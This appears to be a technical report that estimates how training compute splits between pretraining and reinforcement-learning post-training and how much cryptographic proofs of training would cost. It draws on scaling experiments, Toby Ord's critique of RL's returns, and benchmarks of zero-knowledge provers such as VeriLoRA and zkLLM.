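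Although pretraining's share has fallen, spending on it has grown. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. From early 2024 to late 2026, growth at those rates multiplies total spending by 20 to 45. Pretraining's share fell to about a tenth of what it was, so spending on it still rose two- to fivefold, while spending on post-training rose more than 200-fold. If the additional pretraining money went into larger runs, proving pretraining has become more expensive, even though skipping that proof would now save a smaller fraction of the total.

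### Whether RL has overtaken pretraining for good

Lambert judges that "on balance RL now uses more compute than pre-training", with much of RL's compute going to rollouts. The evidence supports this in GPU-hours for the heaviest users of RL, including Beam, his example. It is less certain in FLOP. Under Epoch's higher assumptions about utilization, Beam's RL took about as many FLOP as its pretraining, so $S$ is about 2. Under the lower assumptions, RL took about half as many FLOP as pretraining, so $S$ is about 3.

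Patel expects research to take a larger share of the labs' compute. He predicts that most of it will go to "forward passes for training", meaning text that models generate to learn from, and admits that few people share this view. He argues that a larger share of Anthropic's new capacity must be going to research, because the company keeps adding more compute every month while its revenue is growing more slowly. This inference is shaky, because Patel also says that the labs are holding back their best models, which alone would slow revenue growth.

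If he is right about forward passes, the saving shrinks for a proof that includes the rollouts. The saving from proving only the updates stays the same unless the developer also trains on more tokens.

Other analysts expect pretraining to grow again. Kourabi and Patel say the labs are "laser focused" on scaling RL, but that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained a lot from larger pretraining runs while OpenAI kept reusing GPT-4o. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. However, that prediction is about pretraining and post-training combined, and OpenAI could reach a higher total by increasing RL alone.

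Much larger pretraining runs also need much more hardware. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You calculates that training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold growth each year, which might be feasible. Companies also need chips for users and experiments, so they cannot devote all of them to such a run.

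A return to scaling pretraining would restore the saving only if pretraining data grew faster than RL rollouts. By the token-counting rule, the number of parameters cancels out of $r$, because a larger model uses more compute per token in RL as well as in pretraining. If a developer scaled pretraining compute a hundredfold, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and kept the number of RL tokens the same, $r$ would fall only tenfold. Starting from an $r$ of 1, $S$ would rise from 2 to 11. If the number of RL tokens also grew tenfold, $S$ would stay at 2.

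Newer estimates do not yet show how much of any named frontier model's training compute went to post-training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from September 2026, tracks compute by company. For example, it reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Such totals put an upper limit on the size of a training run, but they do not break it down by stage.

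The disagreement about the future is therefore about how much a model gains from more RL. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that the returns are poor. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. If he is right, developers would have good reason to stop increasing RL once it is no longer a small part of the budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but objects that there is little data on RL scaling.

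## What scaling experiments say about where the share is heading

Scaling experiments can help determine whether a developer with a fixed compute budget should keep shifting compute from pretraining to RL, while industry trends show only how much compute developers use for RL. In these experiments, researchers train many models with different amounts of compute, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the results of larger runs.

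### A chess experiment that varies both stages

Most scaling studies vary one stage and hold the other fixed, because varying both takes too much compute with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varies both by using chess instead of language, which reduces the compute enough to make this practical. Each move becomes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The researchers collected 54 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess and pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token.

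They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with synthetic reasoning that listed several possible continuations of the game and then gave an answer. In the RL stage, the models attempted more puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was correct.

For the main experiment, the researchers used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They took base models with different amounts of pretraining, up to $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and ran RL on each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, which they summarized in one law:

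$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

$R$ is the fraction of puzzles that the finished model solves on its first attempt, measured on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $L$ is the pretraining loss, the base model's prediction error on games it has not seen. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, $10^{20}$ FLOP. So $f(L)$ is the score after exactly that much RL, and $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The two functions are

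$$f(L) = c_1 + c_2\, e^{-c_3 L}, \qquad g(N,T) = c_4 + c_5 \log_{10} N + c_6 \log_{10} T,$$

where $c_1$ to $c_6$ are constants fitted to the runs. To score a recipe without training it, the researchers also predict the loss:

$$L = 0.41 + \frac{a}{N^{0.40}} + \frac{b}{T^{0.68}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted as well. The 0.41 is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset.

Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL by lowering the loss, and more pretraining tokens make each further increase in RL raise the score by more. When the researchers refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised $g$ by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

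### The best split in chess

The researchers used the law to search for the best split between pretraining and RL at budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP. They also read the best splits directly off the measured runs. The saving factor is 1 divided by RL's share:

| Case | RL's share of compute | $r$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters, measured, small budget | 5% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 20 million parameters, measured, large budget | 32% | 0.47 | 3.1 |
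| Fitted law, where 50 million parameters becomes the best size | 20% | 0.25 | 5 |
| Fitted law, where 680 million parameters becomes the best size | 28% | 0.39 | 3.6 |

These values apply to a proof of RL alone. The fine-tuning stage used about 300 million tokens for every model, so proving it too would lower $S$, especially at small budgets.

RL's share rises with the budget in both analyses. With a small budget, starting RL early is not worthwhile because the base model is too weak to benefit. As pretraining continues, its gains shrink and RL becomes the better use of compute. The share rises more slowly when the developer can also choose a larger model, presumably because a larger model benefits more from extra pretraining.

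Equal returns call for an even split, and the same reasoning extends to unequal ones. Let $G_{\text{pre}}$ and $G_{\text{RL}}$ be the gains from increasing pretraining or RL compute by the same small percentage. At the best split, one more FLOP is worth the same in either stage, so

$$\frac{G_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{RL}}} = \frac{G_{\text{pre}}}{C_{\text{pre}}}, \qquad r = \frac{G_{\text{RL}}}{G_{\text{pre}}}.$$

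At an RL share of 20 percent, 1 percent more pretraining compute is therefore worth four times as much as 1 percent more RL compute. At 28 percent, it is worth 2.6 times as much.

### Why the chess percentages don't carry over to frontier models

By the paper's estimate of how model size should grow with compute, going from 50 to 680 million parameters takes roughly 70 times as much pretraining compute, and RL's share rises by 8 points over that range. Extending this trend in a straight line to Reflection's Beam, between four and five orders of magnitude further up in compute, would put the best share at about half and $S$ at about 2. The closeness of this result to Beam's actual value is only weak evidence that the trend continues that far.

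The law becomes less accurate just outside the data it was fitted to. When the researchers left out one of the three smaller model sizes, the typical error in the predicted score was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. When they left out the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their scores from smaller ones, the error was 4.8 points, even though those models were only 3.4 times larger than the next size down.

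Pretraining also has different returns in chess than in language. Ten times more data cuts the part of the loss due to limited data by a factor of about 5 in chess, but only by about 2 in language, according to an earlier estimate the paper cites. The best split depends on how quickly these returns run out, so the chess percentages may not apply to text. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it, but they didn't estimate the best split for that model.

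The best RL share also depends on how the model is scored. The percentages above are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When a model had 16 attempts, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. A developer who cared about that score would choose a smaller RL share, and so would save more by proving only the post-training.

Finally, the paper divides a budget of FLOP, but developers pay for GPU time. Under the two corrections used for developers' disclosures, a GPU performs 0.5 or 0.22 times as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pretraining. If the returns are those at the 28 percent split, the best ratio of RL to pretraining would be 0.39 in GPU-hours, but only 0.19 or 0.09 in FLOP. $S$ would then be about 6 or 13 instead of 3.6.

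Even within chess, the predicted score hardly changes near the best split, so a developer could choose a noticeably different share and expect nearly the same score. The rising trend is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### RL on a fixed base model reaches a ceiling

Under the chess law, every tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount, which can't continue indefinitely because no model can solve more than 100 percent of the puzzles. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied how RL levels off, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The researchers mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from training.

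They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check it, they removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. The curve is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the fraction of problems solved after RL compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the fraction solved before RL. $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited RL, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

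In a comparison with four established recipes, ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of 0.02 for estimates of the ceiling. In the runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, $B$ was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, a model reaches 90 percent of its total gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 percent at ten times. Another tenfold increase would add less than 1 percent of the gain. A developer with a fixed base model, recipe and set of problems therefore has reason to stop RL well before 100 times $C_{\text{mid}}$, whatever the budget.

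But developers can raise the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one early comparison. Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised it, though they slowed early progress. A larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute.

The chess experiment supports the same conclusion. Only the 20-million-parameter models had RL runs long enough to show a ceiling. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with more pretraining, so RL cannot fully replace pretraining. Once RL levels off, a better base model may help more than further RL, and the best RL share could fall again.

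Khatri and colleagues left the question of how best to split compute between the training stages to future work. Their largest run used only about a seventieth as many GPU-hours as Beam's RL, without adjusting for differences between chips.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these curves. In its mathematical model, a language model first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes successful strategies more likely. The paper shows that progress then approximately follows a sigmoid (S-shaped, like the curve above) or, over a shorter stretch, a straight line in the logarithm of compute. In the paper's tests, the fitted curves predicted later training better in some domains than in others.

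Their experiments also suggest why RL's share might keep growing after performance in a single subject levels off. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every task. A developer who wants a model to be good at many kinds of work may therefore have to run RL on each one.

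### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's published charts. It compares the gains in o1 from more RL with the gains from more compute per answer. On the AIME contest, 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Since the score rose about half as fast with RL, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more RL. A later chart for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

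Ord compares RL with pretraining using two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more compute per answer. Getting the same gain from RL takes twice as many orders of magnitude as getting it from compute per answer, so matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000,000 times more RL. Up to GPT-4, each generation of GPT models used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before.

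Developers still had good reason to increase RL because they started from so little. The table shows what happens when a developer increases RL tenfold and leaves pretraining unchanged:

| $r$ before | $r$ after | Increase in total training compute | $S$ before | $S$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 times | 101 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 times | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times | 2 | 1.1 |

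The first two tenfold increases in RL compute reduce the saving from a factor of 101 to a factor of 2, but only double total training compute. Developers made these increases despite poor returns because they required relatively little extra compute. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and Ord expected that, from about that point, RL could no longer grow without a large increase in total compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's argument, allows for "another jump or two" in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL.

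If, as Ord's numbers suggest, RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same improvement, a given percentage increase in RL compute brings a third of the gain. The rule for the best split then gives $r = 1/3$ and $S = 4$, so Ord's numbers do not imply that RL's share should return to 1 percent. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that each tenfold increase keeps bringing the same gain, but these values are within the range of the chess results. Even on a pessimistic view of RL, a developer who divides the budget well keeps only a modest saving.

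### How much a model can learn from one reward

Ord's theoretical argument appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every token. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit for a whole rollout. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the information in the reward is

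$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$. For rollouts of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and for rollouts of a million tokens it is at most a millionth of a bit.

If each of Beam's roughly 100 million rollouts had received a pass-or-fail reward, the rewards would have carried at most 100 million bits in total, or about 12 megabytes. Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, would have carried about 9 terabytes.

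Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that partial credit can carry more than 1 bit, and that a bit about whether an attempt succeeded is probably worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. His best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining provides breadth.

### Replies to Ord

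A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) pointed out a gap between the two arguments. If RL always needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve moves sideways but keeps its slope, and under the rule above, only the slopes determine the best split. The slope falls only if RL becomes less informative as training continues.

Longer rollouts could have that effect. Ord replied that DeepSeek's rollouts grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. That would double the number of orders of magnitude of compute needed for a given gain, but Ord estimates that it triples. The reader guessed that the true factor was between 1.5 and 2, partly because better training data would help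 RL. Those values would put the best $r$ at 0.5 to 0.67 and $S$ at 2.5 to 3.

Another reader objected that Ord was comparing the wrong things, because more compute per answer eventually stops helping and RL raises the level at which that happens. A developer therefore runs RL to reach abilities that the old model would not have however much compute it used per answer. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but said his point was that most of the benefit arrives only when users also pay for the longer answers. That affects the price of using a model more than it affects $S$.

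Epoch AI noted that the slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's later version includes a chart that confirms the 100-fold range. Epoch AI also noted that better algorithms can change the slopes. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used older method. If better algorithms doubled the slope behind Ord's estimate, the best $r$ would rise from one third to two thirds, and $S$ would fall from 4 to 2.5. Better RL algorithms can therefore reduce the saving by making it worthwhile to move more of the budget into RL.

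### Poor returns can lower the share or raise it

A developer with a fixed budget and two interchangeable ways to improve a model should spend less on the one with lower returns. If RL's gains shrink faster than pretraining's, RL's share of compute falls and $S$ rises.

Poor returns have the opposite effect, making the last stage larger, when the developer has a fixed goal that only RL can reach. Suppose a developer starts at $r = 0.01$ and wants to raise a score from 33 to 66 percent. At the slope Ord found, this takes 100 times more RL compute, so $r$ rises to 1 and $S$ falls to 2. If each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score by twice as much, one such increase would be enough, leaving $r$ at 0.1 and $S$ at 11.

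A third commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* combined the two cases. For abilities that either stage can teach, the best RL share might be as low as 5 percent. But some skills come only from RL on specific tasks, and developers might value them enough to put 70 percent of training compute into RL. These percentages, which are illustrations rather than estimates, correspond to $S$ values of 20 and 1.4.

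The developers with the heaviest RL seem closer to the second case. Reflection wanted a model that finishes long tasks in few tokens, and more pretraining on ordinary text would probably not have taught it that. Because of the ceiling, more RL on the same tasks eventually achieves almost nothing. The developer can then add new tasks, which increases RL compute further, or move some of the budget back to pretraining, which raises $S$ again.

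## Measured costs of proving training steps and generated text

The saving factor doesn't measure how much work the remaining proof takes, and setting $\rho$ to 1 assumes that a FLOP takes as much work to prove in RL as in pretraining. Existing measurements cover proofs of single training steps and of passages of generated text, almost all on models with at most 13 billion parameters.

### How a prover handles one update step

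Proof systems work with exact integers modulo a large prime, but ordinary training uses rounded decimals. The prover therefore converts the weights and data to integers, repeats the training step in modular arithmetic and keeps every intermediate value.

Most of the arithmetic consists of matrix products. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix $A$ by a matrix $B$ to get $C$. The prover extends each matrix to a polynomial, written $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$, which gives the matrix's entries when its inputs are row and column numbers in binary. The verifier picks a random point $(u, v)$, and the prover has to show that

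$$\tilde C(u,v) = \sum_{w} \tilde A(u,w)\,\tilde B(w,v),$$

where $w$ runs over the columns of $A$. If even one entry of $C$ were wrong, the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random point. The sumcheck protocol then reduces the sum to one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$. The backward pass consists largely of further matrix products, which the prover handles in the same way.

Lookups cover the non-linear functions. To show that the values $s_1, \dots, s_D$ all appear among the table's entries $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the prover counts how often it used each entry, calls this count $m_j$, and proves that

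$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{X+s_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{X+t_j}$$

holds at a random $X$. Softmax needs the exponential of every attention score, and a table of all possible scores would be far too large. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, solved this by splitting each score into short digits, looking up the exponential of each digit and multiplying the results. Liao and colleagues use five digits per score and tables with 65,536 entries. On a text of 2,048 tokens, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters has about 4.3 billion attention scores, so its softmax alone takes more than 20 billion lookups.

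Sumchecks and lookups end in claims about the values of polynomials at single points. The prover supports these claims by opening commitments, which means proving that each claimed value matches the weights or intermediate values it committed to earlier.

Proving is slow partly because the numbers are large. Most provers for large models build their commitments from elliptic curves, which use numbers of about 256 bits. According to Xia and colleagues, multiplying two such numbers takes several integer operations, while GPUs reach their peak rate on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, in special matrix units that most provers leave idle.

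### What a proved training step costs

The earliest proofs of deep-network training covered image models. According to Liao and colleagues, zkDL (2023) proved an epoch of training for networks with tens of millions of parameters in under a minute. Kaizen (2024) combined its proofs of individual training steps into a single proof, which is 1.63 megabytes according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Also in 2024, Sun and colleagues wrote that extending such proofs to the training of large language models "may pose insurmountable challenges".

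Two years later, Liao and colleagues used their VeriLoRA system to prove individual training steps of such models. On one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, proving a low-rank adapter step on a single training example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the base model took another 156 to 554 seconds, but the prover has to do that only once.

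The paper describes this as about 1,000 times slower than a step without a proof, but its own timings give a ratio of 137 for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose plain step took 0.89 seconds. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview by the consultancy noze, found a similar discrepancy in another 2026 paper, which mentions a thousandfold increase but gives timings that differ by a factor of 75.

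Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves and reported a much larger slowdown. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, they measured 253 seconds and reported a slowdown of 11,100 times, which implies that a plain step takes 23 milliseconds. But by the $4ND$ rule for adapters, the step needs about $5.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, which would take an A100 0.18 seconds even at its peak rate. Their plain measurement therefore probably covered only part of the model. Liao and colleagues give 1.12 seconds for a plain step of the same model, which would make the slowdown about 230 times.

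Proving a small fine-tuning job is already affordable. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes about 4,900 steps, each on one text of 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds to prove one such step for a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving the whole job would take about 440 GPU-hours and cost less than 900 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour.

Liao and colleagues report that checking the proof of a training step takes less than 4 seconds, but Xia and colleagues measured 12 to 47 seconds, depending on the model and the length of the text. At 40 seconds each, checking ten thousand steps one by one would take more than four days.

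Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system by Akgül and colleagues, avoids this by folding the step proofs into a certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step for adapters of ranks 8 and 16 on texts of 2,048 tokens, where the rank sets how many weights the adapter adds to the model. At that speed, proving one pass over their 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 15 to 27 hours.

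It is hard to tell whether this system is faster than VeriLoRA. Xia and colleagues list two to four GPUs for it but mark the size of its model as unreported, so its slowdown factor can't be calculated. Akgül and colleagues' formula for the size of a step's proof counts the adapter's weights and the attention but omits the products with the frozen weights, which make up most of a step's arithmetic. VeriLoRA's figures are a safer basis for an estimate because they are for named models and a second team has measured them.

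### Longer texts cost more per token

Xia and colleagues also varied the length of the text and timed the parts of the proof separately:

| Length in tokens | 7-billion model, seconds | Seconds per token | 13-billion model, seconds | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.0 | 0.59 | 44.7 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 76.1 | 0.15 | 94.8 | 0.19 |
| 2,048 | 253 | 0.12 | 327 | 0.16 |

Opening the fixed weights of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds at every text length, because the weights are the same for any text. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. The weights' share of the proving time fell from 30 percent to under 5 percent. The proving time per token drops at first because a longer text spreads the fixed time for the weights over more tokens.

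The drop does not continue, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. A quadratic curve through the three measurements for the 7-billion model gives the proving time per token, in seconds, as

$$\kappa(\ell) \approx \frac{33}{\ell} + 0.076 + 0.000015\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the length in tokens. The first term is the fixed cost and the last comes from attention. By this formula, the cheapest length is about 1,500 tokens. At 72,000 tokens, the rough estimate for an average Beam rollout, a token takes about 1.2 seconds to prove, more than nine times as long as at 2,048. One such rollout would keep an A100 busy for almost a day.

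This extrapolates the curve to 35 times the longest text measured. The three measurements are just enough to fix the curve's three coefficients, so no data are left to test its shape. The curve also describes a model in which every token attends to all earlier ones in every layer. Many newer models restrict attention in most of their layers to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and their proofs would grow more slowly. Even so, the main advantage of adapters for a prover, commitments to a frozen base model, hardly matters for long rollouts.

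Memory is another obstacle. Proving the 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took 56 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. A rollout of 72,000 tokens has about 1,200 times as many attention scores as a text of 2,048 tokens, so a prover would have to split the work into pieces or spread it over many GPUs.

### Training all the weights

Developers usually update all the weights in RL and pretraining, which gives a prover three additional tasks, one of which is to prove a gradient for every weight matrix. This raises the plain arithmetic from $4ND$ to $6ND$, so the proof probably grows by half at most.

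The weights also change with every step, so the prover has to commit to them again each time. Liao and colleagues needed 232 seconds to do this for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, almost as long as Xia and colleagues took to prove a whole adapter step.

The optimizer's computation must also be proved. AdamW, which Akgül and colleagues prove for adapters, keeps two running averages for each trained weight and divides one by the square root of the other. With 7 billion trained weights, the square roots alone need at least 7 billion lookups per step, about a third as many as softmax needs for one text of 2,048 tokens.

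For a batch of one example, as in VeriLoRA's tests, the new commitment would nearly double the proving time. In real training it adds little time per example, because a developer updates the weights once per batch. A pretraining batch of 4 million tokens holds about 2,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the commitment's 232 seconds come to 0.12 seconds per text, compared with 253 seconds for the rest of the proof. RL batches are often smaller, but with the 128 rollouts per step in *Glasseek*, the commitment would still add only 1.8 seconds per rollout. Figures for adapters are therefore a better guide to full training than the one-example case suggests.

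### Proofs of generated text

A complete proof of RL also has to show that the model generated its rollouts. Sun and colleagues timed the proof of a forward pass over 2,048 tokens, again on an A100. The proof took 620 seconds for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 803 seconds with 13 billion, or 0.30 and 0.39 seconds per token.

Once an answer has been generated, the prover can prove a single forward pass over the whole text instead of a separate pass for each token. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so running the finished text through the model once yields its predictions at every position. The prover then has to show that each token follows from the prediction for its position. Proving a separate pass for each token could take up to 19 days for a 2,048-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model.

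*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to prove all the text of an agent's session at once, including the steps where it calls tools. On GPT-2, with a 512-token transcript, the prover took 0.40 seconds per token and was 767 times as fast as an earlier system that proves one token at a time. Xia and colleagues list 0.30 seconds per token for a later version.

zkAgent also deals with the tools. For a web service, it adds a proof that the reply came over an authenticated connection, and for a program, a proof that the program ran correctly. One session of a coding assistant took 100 seconds to prove. An RL rollout for software engineering can run to hundreds of turns with heavy test suites, so this session says little about the cost of proving such an environment.

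*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished sequence. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. At 86 tokens per minute, proving a rollout of 72,000 tokens would take 14 hours. Beam has about 85 times as many active parameters as that Gemma 3 model, and its RL had roughly 100 million rollouts.

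The company Attestable reports the fastest published figure, proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. That is 0.019 seconds per token, about a twentieth of zkLLM's time, for a model more than twice as large. According to noze, the prover handles at most 16,000 tokens and rounds all matrix products to integers, and the company has not named its proof system or published a security analysis. Attestable has published no figures for training.

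### Whether ρ is near 1

None of these systems has proved an RL update on a language model, so $\rho$ has to be estimated from the parts of an update. An RL update differs from a supervised one mainly in its loss, the quantity that training reduces. The RL loss adds a few operations per token, which is negligible next to the billions of operations per token in the network itself.

Rollouts consist only of forward passes, so it matters whether a FLOP takes as long to prove in a forward pass as in a backward pass. VeriLoRA suggests that it does. In Liao and colleagues' charts, neither pass takes more than about 140 of the 249 seconds of proving time for the largest model, so each takes roughly half. The FLOPs in an adapter training step are also split about equally between the two passes.

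Comparing proving times across different systems would be misleading. zkLLM takes 620 seconds to prove a forward pass of the 7-billion-parameter model, while VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues' tests, takes 253 seconds to prove a forward and a backward pass over the same number of tokens. These times would imply that a forward pass alone takes about five times as long to prove per FLOP as the two passes together. The difference comes from the software, since both systems ran on A100s and use the same basic methods.

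For texts of similar length, then, $\rho$ is probably close to 1. It may be lower when one proved forward pass can be used for both the rollout and the update.

Long rollouts raise $\rho$. By the fitted curve, proving time per token rises more than ninefold as length grows from 2,048 to 72,000 tokens. The plain arithmetic per token rises only two- to threefold for a model of LLaMA-2's shape, because attention is a small part of that arithmetic at 2,048 tokens. $\rho$ would then be 3 to 4.

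For such rollouts it is simpler to leave out FLOP and count tokens, weighted by their proving time:

$$S = 1 + \frac{D_{\text{pre}}\,\kappa(\ell_{\text{pre}})}{D_{\text{RL}}\,\kappa(\ell_{\text{RL}})}.$$

Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, and its RL perhaps 7.2 trillion. If a token took equally long to prove in both stages, $S$ would be 4.3. With pretraining texts of an assumed 8,192 tokens and rollouts of 72,000, the curve gives proving times of 0.20 and 1.2 seconds per token, which lowers $S$ to 1.6. The true value probably lies between these figures, depending on how Beam handles attention. Low GPU utilization in RL makes the saving larger than an estimate based on GPU-hours, but long rollouts can cancel much of that gain.

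### An extrapolation to R1 and Beam

Nobody has proved a training run close to the size of R1's or Beam's, so a rough estimate of the overhead requires a general slowdown factor. Comparing the systems by the FLOP they prove is more reliable than using their own timings without proofs. The table gives the slowdown first against the GPU's peak rate and then against a training run at 25 percent utilization, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for pretraining. The last row assumes all 31 billion parameters are active.

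| System | Computation proved | Slowdown against peak | Slowdown at 25% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Forward pass, 13 billion parameters | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter step, 7 billion parameters | 1,400 | 340 |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter step, 13 billion parameters | 960 | 240 |
| Attestable | Generated text, 31 billion parameters | 300 | 75 |

A factor of 1,000 is thus a round number toward the high end. At that factor, proving the 140,000 GPU-hours of RL that DeepSeek disclosed for R1 and R1-Zero would take 140 million GPU-hours, over 50 times as many as pretraining their base model. That would take almost eight years on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. Proving only R1's run would take 41 million GPU-hours, or 15 times as many as the pretraining.

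If proving multiplies the compute by 1,000, Beam's 7.1 million GPU-hours of RL become 7.1 billion. That would take 77 years on the roughly 10,500 GPUs that Reflection used for this stage and cost about 14 billion dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour.

Since GPU-hours include idle time, an alternative is to divide each stage's FLOP by VeriLoRA's measured rate for the 7-billion-parameter model, about $8 \times 10^{14}$ proved FLOP per A100-hour. The RL ranges come from the two utilization corrections.

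| Stage | GPU-hours used | Proof at 1,000 times | Proof at VeriLoRA's rate, in A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, own RL run | 41,000 | 41 million | 10–22 million |
| R1 with R1-Zero | 142,000 | 142 million | 34–77 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2.66 million | 2.7 billion | 4 billion |
| Beam, RL | 7.1 million | 7.1 billion | 2–4.4 billion |
| Beam, pretraining | 3.2 million | 3.2 billion | 4 billion |

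The two methods agree to within a factor of about four. By either method, the developer of Beam would save a few billion GPU-hours by not proving pretraining, but would still need a few billion to prove post-training.

All these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. They may be too high for large models, because the benchmarks used small ones and the slowdown tends to shrink as models grow. Sun and colleagues needed 74 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 713 seconds for one with 13 billion, so proving time rose less than tenfold while size rose about a hundredfold. Proving effort depends more on the number of intermediate values than on the number of multiplications, which grows faster as layers get wider. The figures may be too low for long rollouts, because VeriLoRA's measurements stop at 2,048 tokens and the rate in the table doesn't include any extra proving work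 for longer sequences.

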